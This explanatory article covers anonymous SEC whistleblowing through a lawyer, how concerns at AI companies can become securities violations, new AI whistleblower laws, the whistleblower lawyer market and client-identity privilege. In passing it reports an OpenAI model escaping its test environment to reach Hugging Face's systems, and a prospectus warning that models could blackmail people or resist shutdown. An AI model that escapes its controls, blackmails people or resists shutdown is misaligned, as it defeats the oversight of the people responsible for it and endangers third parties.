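# Anonymous whistleblowing through a lawyer under SEC rules

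## What the SEC whistleblower program is and what "anonymous" means in it

The whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report violations of the federal securities laws. It also lets them report without telling the agency who they are if a lawyer files the report for them. Congress created the program in July 2010, and the SEC's rules for it took effect in August 2011.

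The SEC is the federal agency that enforces the laws on shares, bonds and statements to investors. Its staff investigate fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and false financial reporting, and it then brings cases in federal court or in its own administrative proceedings. It can obtain civil penalties and disgorgement, which requires wrongdoers to give up their profits. For the fiscal year ended 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions and orders for $1.095 billion in monetary relief, about two-thirds of it disgorgement and interest. The Department of Justice handles criminal prosecution and may use the same tip.

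The SEC sees most frauds from the outside. Congress tried to change that with the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, which added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. According to the Senate report on the bill, which the SEC (2010) quoted when it proposed its rules, the aim was to "motivate those with inside knowledge to come forward and assist the Government". Insiders have good reasons to keep quiet, and when the SEC (2011) adopted the final rules, it cited retaliation, harassment and other social pressures. It predicted that money would bring forward people who would otherwise have told nobody, though it acknowledged that many whistleblowers act out of conscience, without any payment.

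### What Section 21F offers

The SEC pays an award to a person who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million, which the SEC calls a covered action. "Voluntarily" means before investigators ask that person or the person's lawyer about the subject. Information is "original" if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. The awards in a covered action total 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, however many people share them. If the SEC collects $20 million, the whistleblowers divide between $2 million and $6 million.

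Even a large sanction may produce no payment for the whistleblower if the SEC has not collected any of it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who won an award for helping staff untangle complicated transactions among many entities, but received no payment because the SEC had collected no money by the time of its order. The report also explains how the agency sets an award within the range. Since December 2020 it has presumed the full 30% where it does not expect the award to exceed $5 million and no negative factor applies to the claimant. In other cases it weighs the value of the information and help against the negative factors, which are unreasonable delay, involvement in the misconduct, and interference with the employer's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the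 misconduct. Someone who spends a long time weighing the risk of exposure before reporting may therefore receive a smaller award.

Section 21F also bars the SEC, with exceptions, from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This covers the whistleblower's name as well as a memo or detail that points to one person.

The law forbids employers to retaliate against employees for reporting to the SEC, and the SEC can sue employers that do. To be protected, an employee needs what the 2011 rules call a reasonable belief in a possible violation, meaning one that the employee sincerely holds and that a colleague in a similar position might share. The protection applies even if the tip never earns an award. But it is a remedy for employees whose employer has already identified them, or thinks it has, so it cannot replace anonymity.

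### Hidden from the public, the employer or the agency

People use the word "anonymous" loosely about this program. News reports call a whistleblower anonymous when the SEC announces an award without naming the recipient. *Anonymous Whistleblowing*, an explainer by Stock and Zuckerman, lawyers who represent such clients, gives the example of an award of more than $30 million, the largest up to then. The SEC disclosed that the recipient lived in a foreign country and had provided key original information, but it did not identify the enforcement case. Nobody could tell from the announcement who the person was, but the SEC knew, because it does not pay an award until it learns the recipient's identity.

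A whistleblower's identity is easiest to keep from the public. The SEC already treats information it gathers in investigations as nonpublic, and Section 21F adds a legal duty of confidentiality. These protections apply even to whistleblowers who give the SEC their names.

Keeping a whistleblower's identity from their employer is harder, partly because the SEC's own conduct could reveal it. Lawyers ordinarily contact the other side's people only through their counsel, but Rule 21F-17(b), adopted in 2011, lets SEC staff speak directly with an employee who has approached them, without asking the company's counsel. The SEC explained that employees could then communicate with it without fearing that the contact itself would expose them to their employer. The SEC's confidentiality duty has exceptions, though, and a lawsuit can require the agency to give a defendant material that identifies the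 source. An employer may also work out who the whistleblower is from what it already knows.

The two ways of filing differ in whether the SEC itself learns the reporter's name. In a confidential submission, the reporter's name goes on Form TCR, the SEC's form for a "tip, complaint or referral", and the agency has to protect it. In an anonymous submission, the form carries the name and contact details of the reporter's lawyer, who keeps the reporter's name on file. This is the only way within the award program to keep the name from the SEC.

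Whistleblowers withhold their names from the SEC, even though it must keep them confidential, mainly because the law allows it to share identifying information with prosecutors, other regulators and foreign authorities under certain conditions. The SEC cannot share a name it has never had, but it can still share the documents. It may also be able to work out who wrote a tip from its contents. Stock and Zuckerman point out that a report that plainly comes from a senior executive is more credible for that reason, but also easier to trace. They advise clients to weigh the risk of being recognised against the risk that the SEC will pass over a vaguer tip.

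A whistleblower who wants an award can stay anonymous to the SEC only temporarily. Section 21F requires whistleblowers to disclose their identity before the SEC pays an award, and in practice they give their name on the application form. By then the enforcement case is over, and the SEC still keeps the name from the public. A whistleblower who never claims an award doesn't have to take this step, though the SEC can demand their name earlier if it suspects them of lying.

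### Why the SEC requires a lawyer

In Section 21F(d)(2)(A), Congress requires a whistleblower who makes an anonymous claim for an award to have counsel, meaning a lawyer who represents them before the SEC. Someone who mails an unsigned letter and wants no payment does not need a lawyer, but is also outside the award program. The SEC's rules add that the lawyer must represent the whistleblower from the first submission, file the form, and certify several things about the client and the tip.

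The SEC's 2010 proposal listed the lawyer among the measures to deter false submissions. The final release of 2011 gives a fuller defence. A lawyer guards against frivolous or false tips and serves as a point of contact, so the staff can ask for more information without exposing the source. The lawyer can also check early on whether the client is eligible for an award, and help draft a submission that gives the SEC as much information as possible, which improves the client's chance of receiving one.

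Only the point about contact depends on anonymity. Drafting help, screening and an eligibility check would improve tips from named people just as much, but the SEC declined to require them for those tips. The law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister proposed requiring a lawyer, accountant or other professional to certify every tip whose author wanted an award. The SEC refused, partly because this would add needlessly to whistleblowers' costs, although it imposed a similar cost on anonymous reporters alone.

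The difference stems from how the program deters lying. Every whistleblower who wants an award must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. The SEC can find a named person who lies, but the threat means little to an anonymous one unless somebody has checked who the person is and kept the signed declaration, which the rules require the lawyer to do. The SEC acknowledged that it is "more constrained" in confirming the information and eligibility of people it cannot identify.

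The SEC also acknowledged that requiring anonymous whistleblowers to find and hire a lawyer may, in some instances, "discourage potential whistleblowers from making submissions of valuable information." It judged the requirement appropriate on balance, but did not estimate how many tips it would lose or how many false ones it would prevent. Congress had already required counsel for anonymous award claims, so the agency's reasoning mostly concerns how early the lawyer must get involved and what the lawyer must vouch for.

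### What commenters objected to in 2010

The proposal drew more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters. Most were about issues other than anonymity, especially whether employees should have to report inside the company first. The few commenters who addressed anonymity disagreed about which way the rules erred.

Some commenters thought the SEC's proposed rules for anonymous tips were too lax. One warned that anonymity could encourage false or overstated claims. The American Bar Association and the law firm Goodwin Procter wanted the lawyer to certify that the client could show "particularized facts suggesting a reasonable probability" of a violation. The SEC rejected this, saying that lawyers already owe it ethical duties and that a certificate of truth and completeness would discourage frivolous tips well enough.

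Another law firm, Eric Dixon LLP, objected from the opposite side that the certificate made lawyers answerable for client fraud they might not know about. The SEC partly accommodated this objection by adding the words "to the best of" the lawyer's knowledge, information and belief, and explained that it would not hold lawyers responsible if they had acted in good faith.

Another commenter argued that the SEC had no authority to compel a lawyer to reveal an anonymous client. The final rules avoid this problem by having the client agree in advance, irrevocably, that the lawyer will hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects deliberate falsehood. The same commenter wanted the SEC to warn whistleblowers whose names it had before making any disclosure that might identify them, so that they could seek a protective order. The SEC refused to commit to this. That strengthens the case for filing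 anonymously, because whistleblowers who give the SEC their names have no right under these rules to advance notice of such a disclosure.

Because anonymous whistleblowers must hire a lawyer, the SEC asked whether it should regulate those lawyers' fees. Several commenters wanted it to ban fees that take a share of the award. Most opposed any fee rule, some because they thought it would make it nearly impossible for corporate whistleblowers to get a lawyer. The SEC left fees to state bar authorities and to the contract between lawyer and client.

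### The size of the program, and how many stay anonymous

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of them, leaving roughly 15,000 from everyone else. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. In fiscal 2025 the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 recipients and denied awards to 275 people. The 48 includes each member of a joint tip and counts twice anyone who won awards in two separate orders. Dividing 48 by 15,000 does not give the odds of success, because investigations take time and most awards in a given year are for tips from earlier years.

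Award totals vary considerably from year to year. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Outten & Golden, puts the fiscal 2024 total at $255 million. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, October to December 2025, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Claimants did better over the full year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) summarises the report the SEC issued on 16 November 2026.

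| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total awarded | Average per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | about $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | about $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | about $2.4 million |

Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, takes the latest figures as a sign that the SEC has become stingier since the years of very large awards, though it still firmly supports the program. The number of awards has gone up. The average award has fallen since 2024, but a few very large cases can change the average substantially.

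The fiscal 2025 report doesn't say how many of these people were anonymous to the SEC. Lawyers' websites often repeat that "almost a quarter" of award recipients filed anonymously through a lawyer, a ten-year-old figure that Stock and Zuckerman trace to the SEC's annual report for 2016. When they wrote, the SEC had received a little over 18,000 tips since the program began, fewer than it now receives in one year. The figure does show that whistleblowers could withhold their names from the agency and still receive an award, and that a fair number did. But because it is a share of recipients rather than tips, it can't be used to judge whether anonymous tips do better or worse than signed ones.

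## Deciding whether a concern at an AI company is one the SEC can act on

The SEC can act only on violations of the federal securities laws, which don't prohibit building a dangerous model. Under Rule 21F-2, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, people become whistleblowers when they give the SEC written information that "relates to a possible violation" of those laws, whether past, ongoing or about to occur. An engineer who reports only that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen has described a danger outside the SEC's remit. For the same reason, the engineer would struggle to claim the SEC whistleblower program's protection against retaliation.

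A discovery about an AI model may interest the SEC because of what the company said about it. Securities law mostly governs what sellers of shares, notes and other investments tell buyers. The whistleblower rules also limit what a company may do to stop someone from talking to the SEC. Anyone deciding whether to report therefore has to look at the company's statements and contracts as well as the model.

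### The company tells investors that the model passed

Suppose a company tests whether a new model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The model fails and staff record the failure, but the company tells investors in a presentation that it passed. A tip about this would have a strong legal basis. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 imposes a similar ban on people who offer or sell securities. Unlike investors who sue for their losses, the SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the false statement or lost money.

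The company would probably fight hardest over whether the concern is "material". A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A failure that delays the company's main product, breaches a contract with a large customer or leads a regulator to intervene clearly affects what the shares are worth, but a failure in a research prototype may not. A safety researcher's tip to the SEC is much stronger if it explains the financial consequence as well as the danger.

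The company's state of mind also matters, because Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness. The researchers who ran the test rarely brief investors. If the chief executive honestly repeated a mistaken summary, the SEC would have to rely on the parts of Section 17(a) that require only negligence. An email showing that the executive had received the real result would make the case much easier. Safety staff often know the result but have never seen the investor presentation.

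In a November 2025 lawsuit, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, alleged that Figure had shown prospective investors a safety plan, then gutted it the same month their investment closed. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if the allegation is true, this is a harder case than the failed test, because a plan that a company later drops was not necessarily false when investors saw it. The SEC would need evidence that Figure never meant to carry out the plan.

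### The company says nothing about the failed test

If the company never mentioned the test to investors, the legal basis is much weaker. Companies have no general duty to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that "pure omissions" do not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only when it makes something the company did say misleading.

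So the insider needs to find a statement that the company's silence makes misleading. If the company told investors "we release only models that pass our safety tests" and then released one that failed, it told a half-truth, and the tip is nearly as strong as if the company had lied about the test result. If it said only that it "takes safety seriously", the SEC has very little basis for acting, because courts tend to treat such phrases as too vague to mislead anyone.

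Staying silent becomes riskier once a company has to file reports with the SEC, because it must then disclose certain things, including the material risks of investing. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that its filings had described cyber intrusions as hypothetical when it knew they had happened. The same question arises if a filing warns that a model "could" escape its controls when staff have already watched it do so.

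The SEC has also used a rule requiring listed companies to have procedures for passing important information to the people who write their disclosures. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included failing to collect and assess employees' complaints of workplace misconduct for this purpose. A listed AI company that kept failed safety tests from its disclosure staff might face a similar charge. But this use stretches the rule, and SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from the Activision case.

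### An employment contract restricts reports to the SEC

A contract that stops employees from going to the SEC can itself break the law, even if nothing is wrong with the company's models. Rule 21F-17(a) (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for information that arises from the legal representation of a client.

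For many insiders this is the easiest violation to document, because the contract is the evidence. The SEC doesn't need to decide whether a test result was material or what an executive knew. A contract that every employee signed also doesn't single out the whistleblower, while a secret test result may be known to only five people. However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. It gives no general right to tell a newspaper or another agency about a dangerous model.

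### Private companies, and what changes when they list

The antifraud rules apply to private companies whenever they sell securities. A start-up that raises money from venture capital funds can usually avoid registering its shares with the SEC, but the ban on fraud still applies. The blood-testing company Theranos never went public, yet in 2018 the SEC charged it and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. In 2025 the agency accused Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping start-up Nate, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers were making them by hand.

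Those cases depended on whether the product worked at all. A false claim about a safety test is usually less directly tied to revenue, so the SEC would have a harder time proving it was material. Private companies publish much less than public ones. They make their statements to investors in presentations and confidential documents, so an insider who has seen them is unusually valuable to the SEC but also easier to identify.

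To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and material risks. Buyers can sue if the statement contains false information or leaves out required facts, usually without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The SEC can issue a stop order suspending a defective registration statement. After listing, the company must file annual and quarterly reports, which an insider can compare with what staff know.

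By December 2026 most of the leading American AI developers were listed or belonged to a listed company. Anthropic announced its S-1 on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026) and amended it on 2 November with updated financial results (Tsai, *Anthropic S-1*, 2026). It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, had gone public in June. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been listed for two decades, and Meta is also listed.

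OpenAI was still private. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork to the SEC, but by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pointing to 2027 for the offering (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Its employees can still report false statements made to its private investors. And because Rule 21F-2 includes violations that are "about to occur", an employee who knows that a draft prospectus contains a false claim can report it before the company publishes the prospectus.

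A public listing helps some insiders more than others, because whether a fact is material depends on the company whose shares people are buying. A failed test that would matter greatly to investors in Anthropic might be trivial to investors in Alphabet, which gets most of its revenue from advertising.

Anthropic's prospectus also shows the difference between a criticism and a tip. It warns that the company's models could blackmail humans or resist shutdown, according to a Register report quoted by Tsai. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the prospectus still downplays the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. That is a criticism of emphasis, which investors can judge by reading the prospectus themselves. A tip would need information they cannot see, such as an undisclosed test result that contradicts a particular sentence in the prospectus.

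### Who may use the information

An award also depends on how the person got the information. The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the government's online text of Rule 21F-4, defines the "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis" that original information must come from.

Independent knowledge means facts that do not come from public sources. It includes what people learn in conversation, so a software engineer who hears about the failed test from a colleague on the evaluation team can report it. Independent analysis can start from public material if it reveals something that is not generally known. A researcher who compared a prospectus with scattered published test results and found a contradiction might qualify. Someone who only repeats a newspaper's allegation does not qualify, unless they were one of the newspaper's sources. If the SEC already knows part of the story, a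 whistleblower can still get credit for information that "materially adds" to it.

The rule then excludes several groups. In its 2010 proposal, the SEC explained that award money might tempt lawyers, auditors and compliance staff to exploit what they learn in their jobs, even though companies rely on them for help obeying the law.

The limits on legal information are the strictest. Nobody can normally earn an award with information from a communication protected by attorney-client privilege. If a company's lawyers commission a review of a model that failed a test, an engineer who knows of the failure only from their privileged memo probably can't use it, but the engineer who ran the test can, because they learned of it through their own work. Lawyers also can't use what they learn while representing a client, unless professional rules allow them to disclose it. An SEC rule allows disclosure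 in some cases, for example to prevent a serious violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

Directors and officers can use what they saw for themselves, but not allegations that somebody brought to them or facts they learned through the company's procedures for handling possible violations. Employees whose principal duties are compliance or internal audit can't use what they learn in that role, and neither can outside firms that do such work or conduct investigations.

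For directors and compliance staff, though not for lawyers, the exclusion falls away in three situations:

- They reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- They reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor.

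The rule does not settle whether AI safety work counts as compliance. Inventing new tests is research, but checking each model against the company's published safety framework looks more like compliance, especially where a law requires the company to follow that framework. Someone whose job is to do those checks should raise the question with counsel before filing.

Such a person can lose their anonymity by waiting out the 120 days, because the period normally starts with a report to someone senior at the company. But if the circumstances indicate that the supervisor or one of the named officers already knew, the 120 days run from when the employee received the information, and the employee never has to raise the matter internally. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days can have the SEC treat the date of the internal report as the date of the tip. However,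 the rule lets the SEC ask the company to confirm that date, which puts the employee's anonymity at risk.

These limits affect the award but not the protection against retaliation, so a compliance officer can report at once and give up the award. Lawyers, however, are still bound by their professional duties.

### Dangers that no securities law covers

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned the government, since most protections for private-sector workers apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

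Two measures address this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill. SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* reproduces its main whistleblower provision.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill before Congress | In force in California |
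| What people may report | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53's own rules for developers |
| Whom it protects | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
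| Whom they may tell | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate |
| Anonymous channel | None | Inside large developers only |

The federal bill would protect the employee in the Hugging Face example if they reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill does not stop anyone from sending a warning unsigned or through a lawyer. But it does not require the recipient to keep the source's identity secret, and a retaliation complaint triggers a notice to the employer. The bill would therefore mainly help people whose employers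 have already identified them, as the SEC program's ban on retaliation does.

The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

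SB 53 is already law, but it sets a much higher bar. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a model escaping into another company's computers might be unable to show a risk that large. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

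The law requires large developers to let employees report anonymously inside the company and to provide monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report, according to the text on FindLaw. Only a select group can use this channel for catastrophic risks, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. It is therefore harder to stay anonymous when reporting a catastrophic risk, because the company knows that the warning probably came from one of its few safety staff. The whistleblower provisions have no arrangement for reporting to the Attorney General anonymously through a lawyer, like the one the SEC has for its own tips.

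SB 53 may still help where the SEC's rules fall short. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whoever the audience is. A company could break California law by falsely claiming in a public safety report that its model had passed a test for such a risk, even if the claim had no connection with a sale of securities. It is uncertain how long the state's rules will last, because Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a federal AI bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

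## Choosing a lawyer, and how far the lawyer can keep the name secret

An insider whose concern falls under the securities laws still needs a lawyer to take the case before filing anonymously. Many lawyers who do this work charge a contingency fee, so the client pays nothing at the start and the lawyer takes a share of any award. This lets an engineer without savings hire the same lawyers as a wealthy executive. But a lawyer paid this way has to choose cases by how much money the SEC is likely to collect, which may have little to do with how dangerous an AI model is.

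### What a case is worth to the lawyer

Lawyers typically charge 30% to 40% of the award, plus costs, according to *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas. Suppose two AI companies lied to investors about failed safety tests. One settles with the SEC for $800,000 and the other for $20 million, and both pay in full.

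| | $800,000 case | $20 million case |
|---|---|---|
| Award (10% to 30%) | None | $2 million to $6 million |
| Lawyer's fee at 30% of the award | None | $600,000 to $1.8 million |
| Lawyer's fee at 40% of the award | None | $800,000 to $2.4 million |
| Left for the whistleblower, before costs | None | $1.2 million to $4.2 million |

The smaller case earns the lawyer nothing because the sanctions fall short of the $1 million threshold, even if the failed test showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen. The SEC's rules allow it to combine sanctions from cases that arise from the same facts. If the company paid $800,000 and its chief executive paid another $300,000 in a separate case, the total would qualify. Even then, the award would be at most $330,000 and the fee at most $132,000, perhaps after several years of work, so a lawyer might reasonably turn the case down.

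It is easy to prove that a contract stops employees from going to the SEC, but the penalties vary widely. The engineering company KBR paid $130,000 in 2015, in the first case of this kind, and the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over agreements its employees had signed. A lawyer who reads an AI company's employment contract can't easily predict whether the company's penalty would be closer to KBR's or D. E. Shaw's.

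Contingency work may also have become less attractive to lawyers. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing from Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, describes reduced SEC enforcement and lower awards. However, it says regulators still prioritize conduct involving AI.

### Free and low-cost help for AI insiders

People with small cases can pay a lawyer by the hour or ask a nonprofit for help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, lists three organisations in *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a page it last updated in November 2025. All three offer free legal advice under attorney-client privilege and let people have a first consultation without giving their names. AIWI's directory also includes Whistleblower Aid, where about half the cases involve technology companies, and the Government Accountability Project, which has defended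 whistleblowers for more than 40 years.

| Organisation | Legal help | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) | Free advice, and grants for outside lawyers and court costs, on US legal issues about AI safety | None |
| Psst.org | Free advice, and limited grants for outside lawyers | Living expenses during proceedings, security, mental health care, media training |
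| The Signals Network | Free advice, and grants for outside lawyers | Much the same as Psst.org, but not long-term living expenses |
| Whistleblower Aid | No fee except a small share of an SEC award | Not listed |
| Government Accountability Project | Greatly reduced rates, sometimes free | Not listed |

LASST may no longer be giving grants. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, marked the fund "Inactive" in its entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* in April 2026, five months after AIWI's update. An insider should ask LASST whether it still has money to give before counting on a grant.

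A free consultation also doesn't give the insider the lawyer needed for an anonymous tip. That lawyer must represent the insider before the SEC from the first submission, perhaps for years, so the insider should ask early whether the organisation will do this or find someone who will. AIWI recommends approaching one organisation at a time, to limit how many people know about the case. Insiders who already have a lawyer can have the lawyer discuss funding with the fund before it has any contact with them.

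The grants matter most if the employer identifies the whistleblower. AIWI estimates that the legal costs of a retaliation case are usually $20,000 to $200,000, and a lawyer hired on contingency for the SEC tip may not have agreed to cover them.

### A market that a few firms dominate

Platt used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain data on every successful whistleblower up to 2020 in the SEC's program and a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Platt found that the SEC had made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without, and had paid them five times as much in total. Clients of one firm received a fifth of the money. About a quarter went to clients of lawyers who had worked for the SEC, and lawyers who had won before secured much larger awards than those who had not.

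Platt concludes that the SEC has in effect handed the job of sifting tips to a small group of unsupervised private lawyers. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken as much as $300 million by 2020. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024) reports that Platt wants the lawyers regulated.

These figures don't show that a well-connected lawyer improves a client's chances. Platt's data cover only people who won, and experienced lawyers can pick the strongest cases, which would probably have done well anyway. Platt is more cautious in the abstract of the full article, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, writing that people with lawyers "appear to significantly outperform" those without.

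Schweller and Schepis (2022), in *WNN Exclusive*, went through the same records and disputed Platt's account. They counted 64 firms with winning clients, of which only 12 had employed former SEC staff, and 54 winners who had no lawyer. They found no document showing favouritism. Their outlet, Whistleblower Network News, has an interest in the matter because the lawyer who represented it in obtaining the records also represents whistleblowers. But their count is compatible with Platt's, because a few firms can take a large share of the money while most winning firms have no SEC connections. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can't go without a lawyer, as those 54 winners did, and has to hire from this market.

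A lawyer's name can also help identify the client. The SEC told Platt which firm had represented each winner except in three cases. Schweller and Schepis say that naming the firm in those cases could have identified the whistleblower.

### The duty of confidentiality and attorney-client privilege

Two rules protect the client's name once the lawyer has it. One is the professional duty of confidentiality, which forbids lawyers to volunteer what they learn while representing a client. If the employer asks who the client is, the lawyer must refuse to say. The New York County Lawyers Association, in an ethics opinion under older state rules, advised that a lawyer should not normally reveal a client's name without permission, whether or not the name is privileged. California law, which matters because several leading AI companies are based there, requires lawyers to preserve a client's secrets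 "at every peril" to themselves.

The duty of confidentiality no longer binds the lawyer when the law compels an answer. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 377* describes the duty as broader than attorney-client privilege but allows a lawyer to reveal a secret if a court orders it. To resist a subpoena, the lawyer needs the privilege, a rule of evidence that protects confidential lawyer-client communications from compelled disclosure.

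Courts usually hold that attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the client's name. The privilege protects what the client told the lawyer to get advice, and in most cases the name reveals none of that. Judges also want to check that the client exists, and people in a lawsuit are entitled to know who their opponents are. A lawyer who still refuses to name the client after the court rejects the privilege claim can go to jail for contempt.

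### Baird v. Koerner

The best-known exception comes from *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 1956 accountants found that some of their clients, who were not under investigation, had underpaid their taxes. The taxpayers' lawyer consulted Alva Baird, a Los Angeles tax specialist, and gave him $12,706.85 without telling him who the taxpayers were. Baird sent the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a cheque for that amount and wrote that it came from one or more taxpayers whose names he did not know.

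Fifteen months later an IRS agent, Laurence Koerner, summoned Baird and asked who had hired him. Baird could not name the taxpayers, and he refused to name the lawyer and accountants who could. A district court held him in contempt. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the IRS wanted the names only to learn which taxpayers thought they had underpaid, which was what the taxpayers had told their lawyers in confidence. It added that the result might differ if the clients had gone to court themselves or had hired the lawyer to help with a future crime.

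An SEC whistleblower also uses a lawyer to give the government something anonymously, but is in a weaker position than the taxpayers. They were admitting their own fault, whereas most whistleblowers accuse somebody else. Also, no judge could have forced Baird to reveal the taxpayers' names, because he never knew them. A whistleblower's lawyer has to know who the client is, because the lawyer must verify the client's identity before certifying the tip to the SEC. The lawyer usually does this by checking a passport or driving licence, according to *How to File Claims Anonymously As An SEC Whistleblower*, a guide by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

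### How later courts narrowed the exception

Other federal courts drew three separate exceptions from Baird, which the Sixth Circuit's *In Re Grand Jury Investigation No. 83-2-35* (1983) set out:

- Naming the client would probably implicate them in the very matter on which they sought legal advice.
- So much of a confidential communication is already known that adding the name would complete its disclosure.
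- The name would be the last link in a chain of evidence leading to the client's indictment.

The Sixth Circuit rejected the "last link" exception because it protects people from prosecution, which is not what the privilege is for. The case concerned Richard Durant, a Detroit lawyer whose firm had received a $15,000 cheque that the FBI traced to stolen money. Durant said that naming the client would implicate them in the matter they had sought advice about, but he offered no evidence. The court upheld the contempt order against him and pointed out that he could have asked to explain himself to the judge in private.

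The Ninth Circuit then read its own precedent narrowly. In *Dole v. Milonas* (1989), it explained that the privilege had applied in *Baird* because naming the clients would in substance have disclosed what they told their lawyer, not because the names were incriminating.

An exception for clients who might incriminate themselves is little help to an innocent whistleblower, who fears being fired more than being prosecuted. The exception for communications that are already largely known looks more promising, because the SEC already has the tip and the name would reveal who told the lawyer everything in it. But the Fourth Circuit rejected a very similar argument in *United States v. Under Seal* (2000).

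In that case, a community group threatened to sue over drug dealing at a building in Washington. A lawyer, Mark Rochon, wrote back that an unnamed client hoped to put the property in his own name and deal with the problems. A grand jury wanted the client's identity. The client argued that naming him would expose a confidence, because the letter had already disclosed why he hired a lawyer. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument, saying that he had authorised the letter, so its contents were no longer confidential, and that he could not "bootstrap a privilege" by disclosing information anonymously.

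A whistleblower who approves a tip to the SEC does much the same thing. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, the lawyer could not rely on the contents of the tip to keep the name secret. The lawyer would have to show that disclosing the name would reveal another confidence that the client never agreed to disclose.

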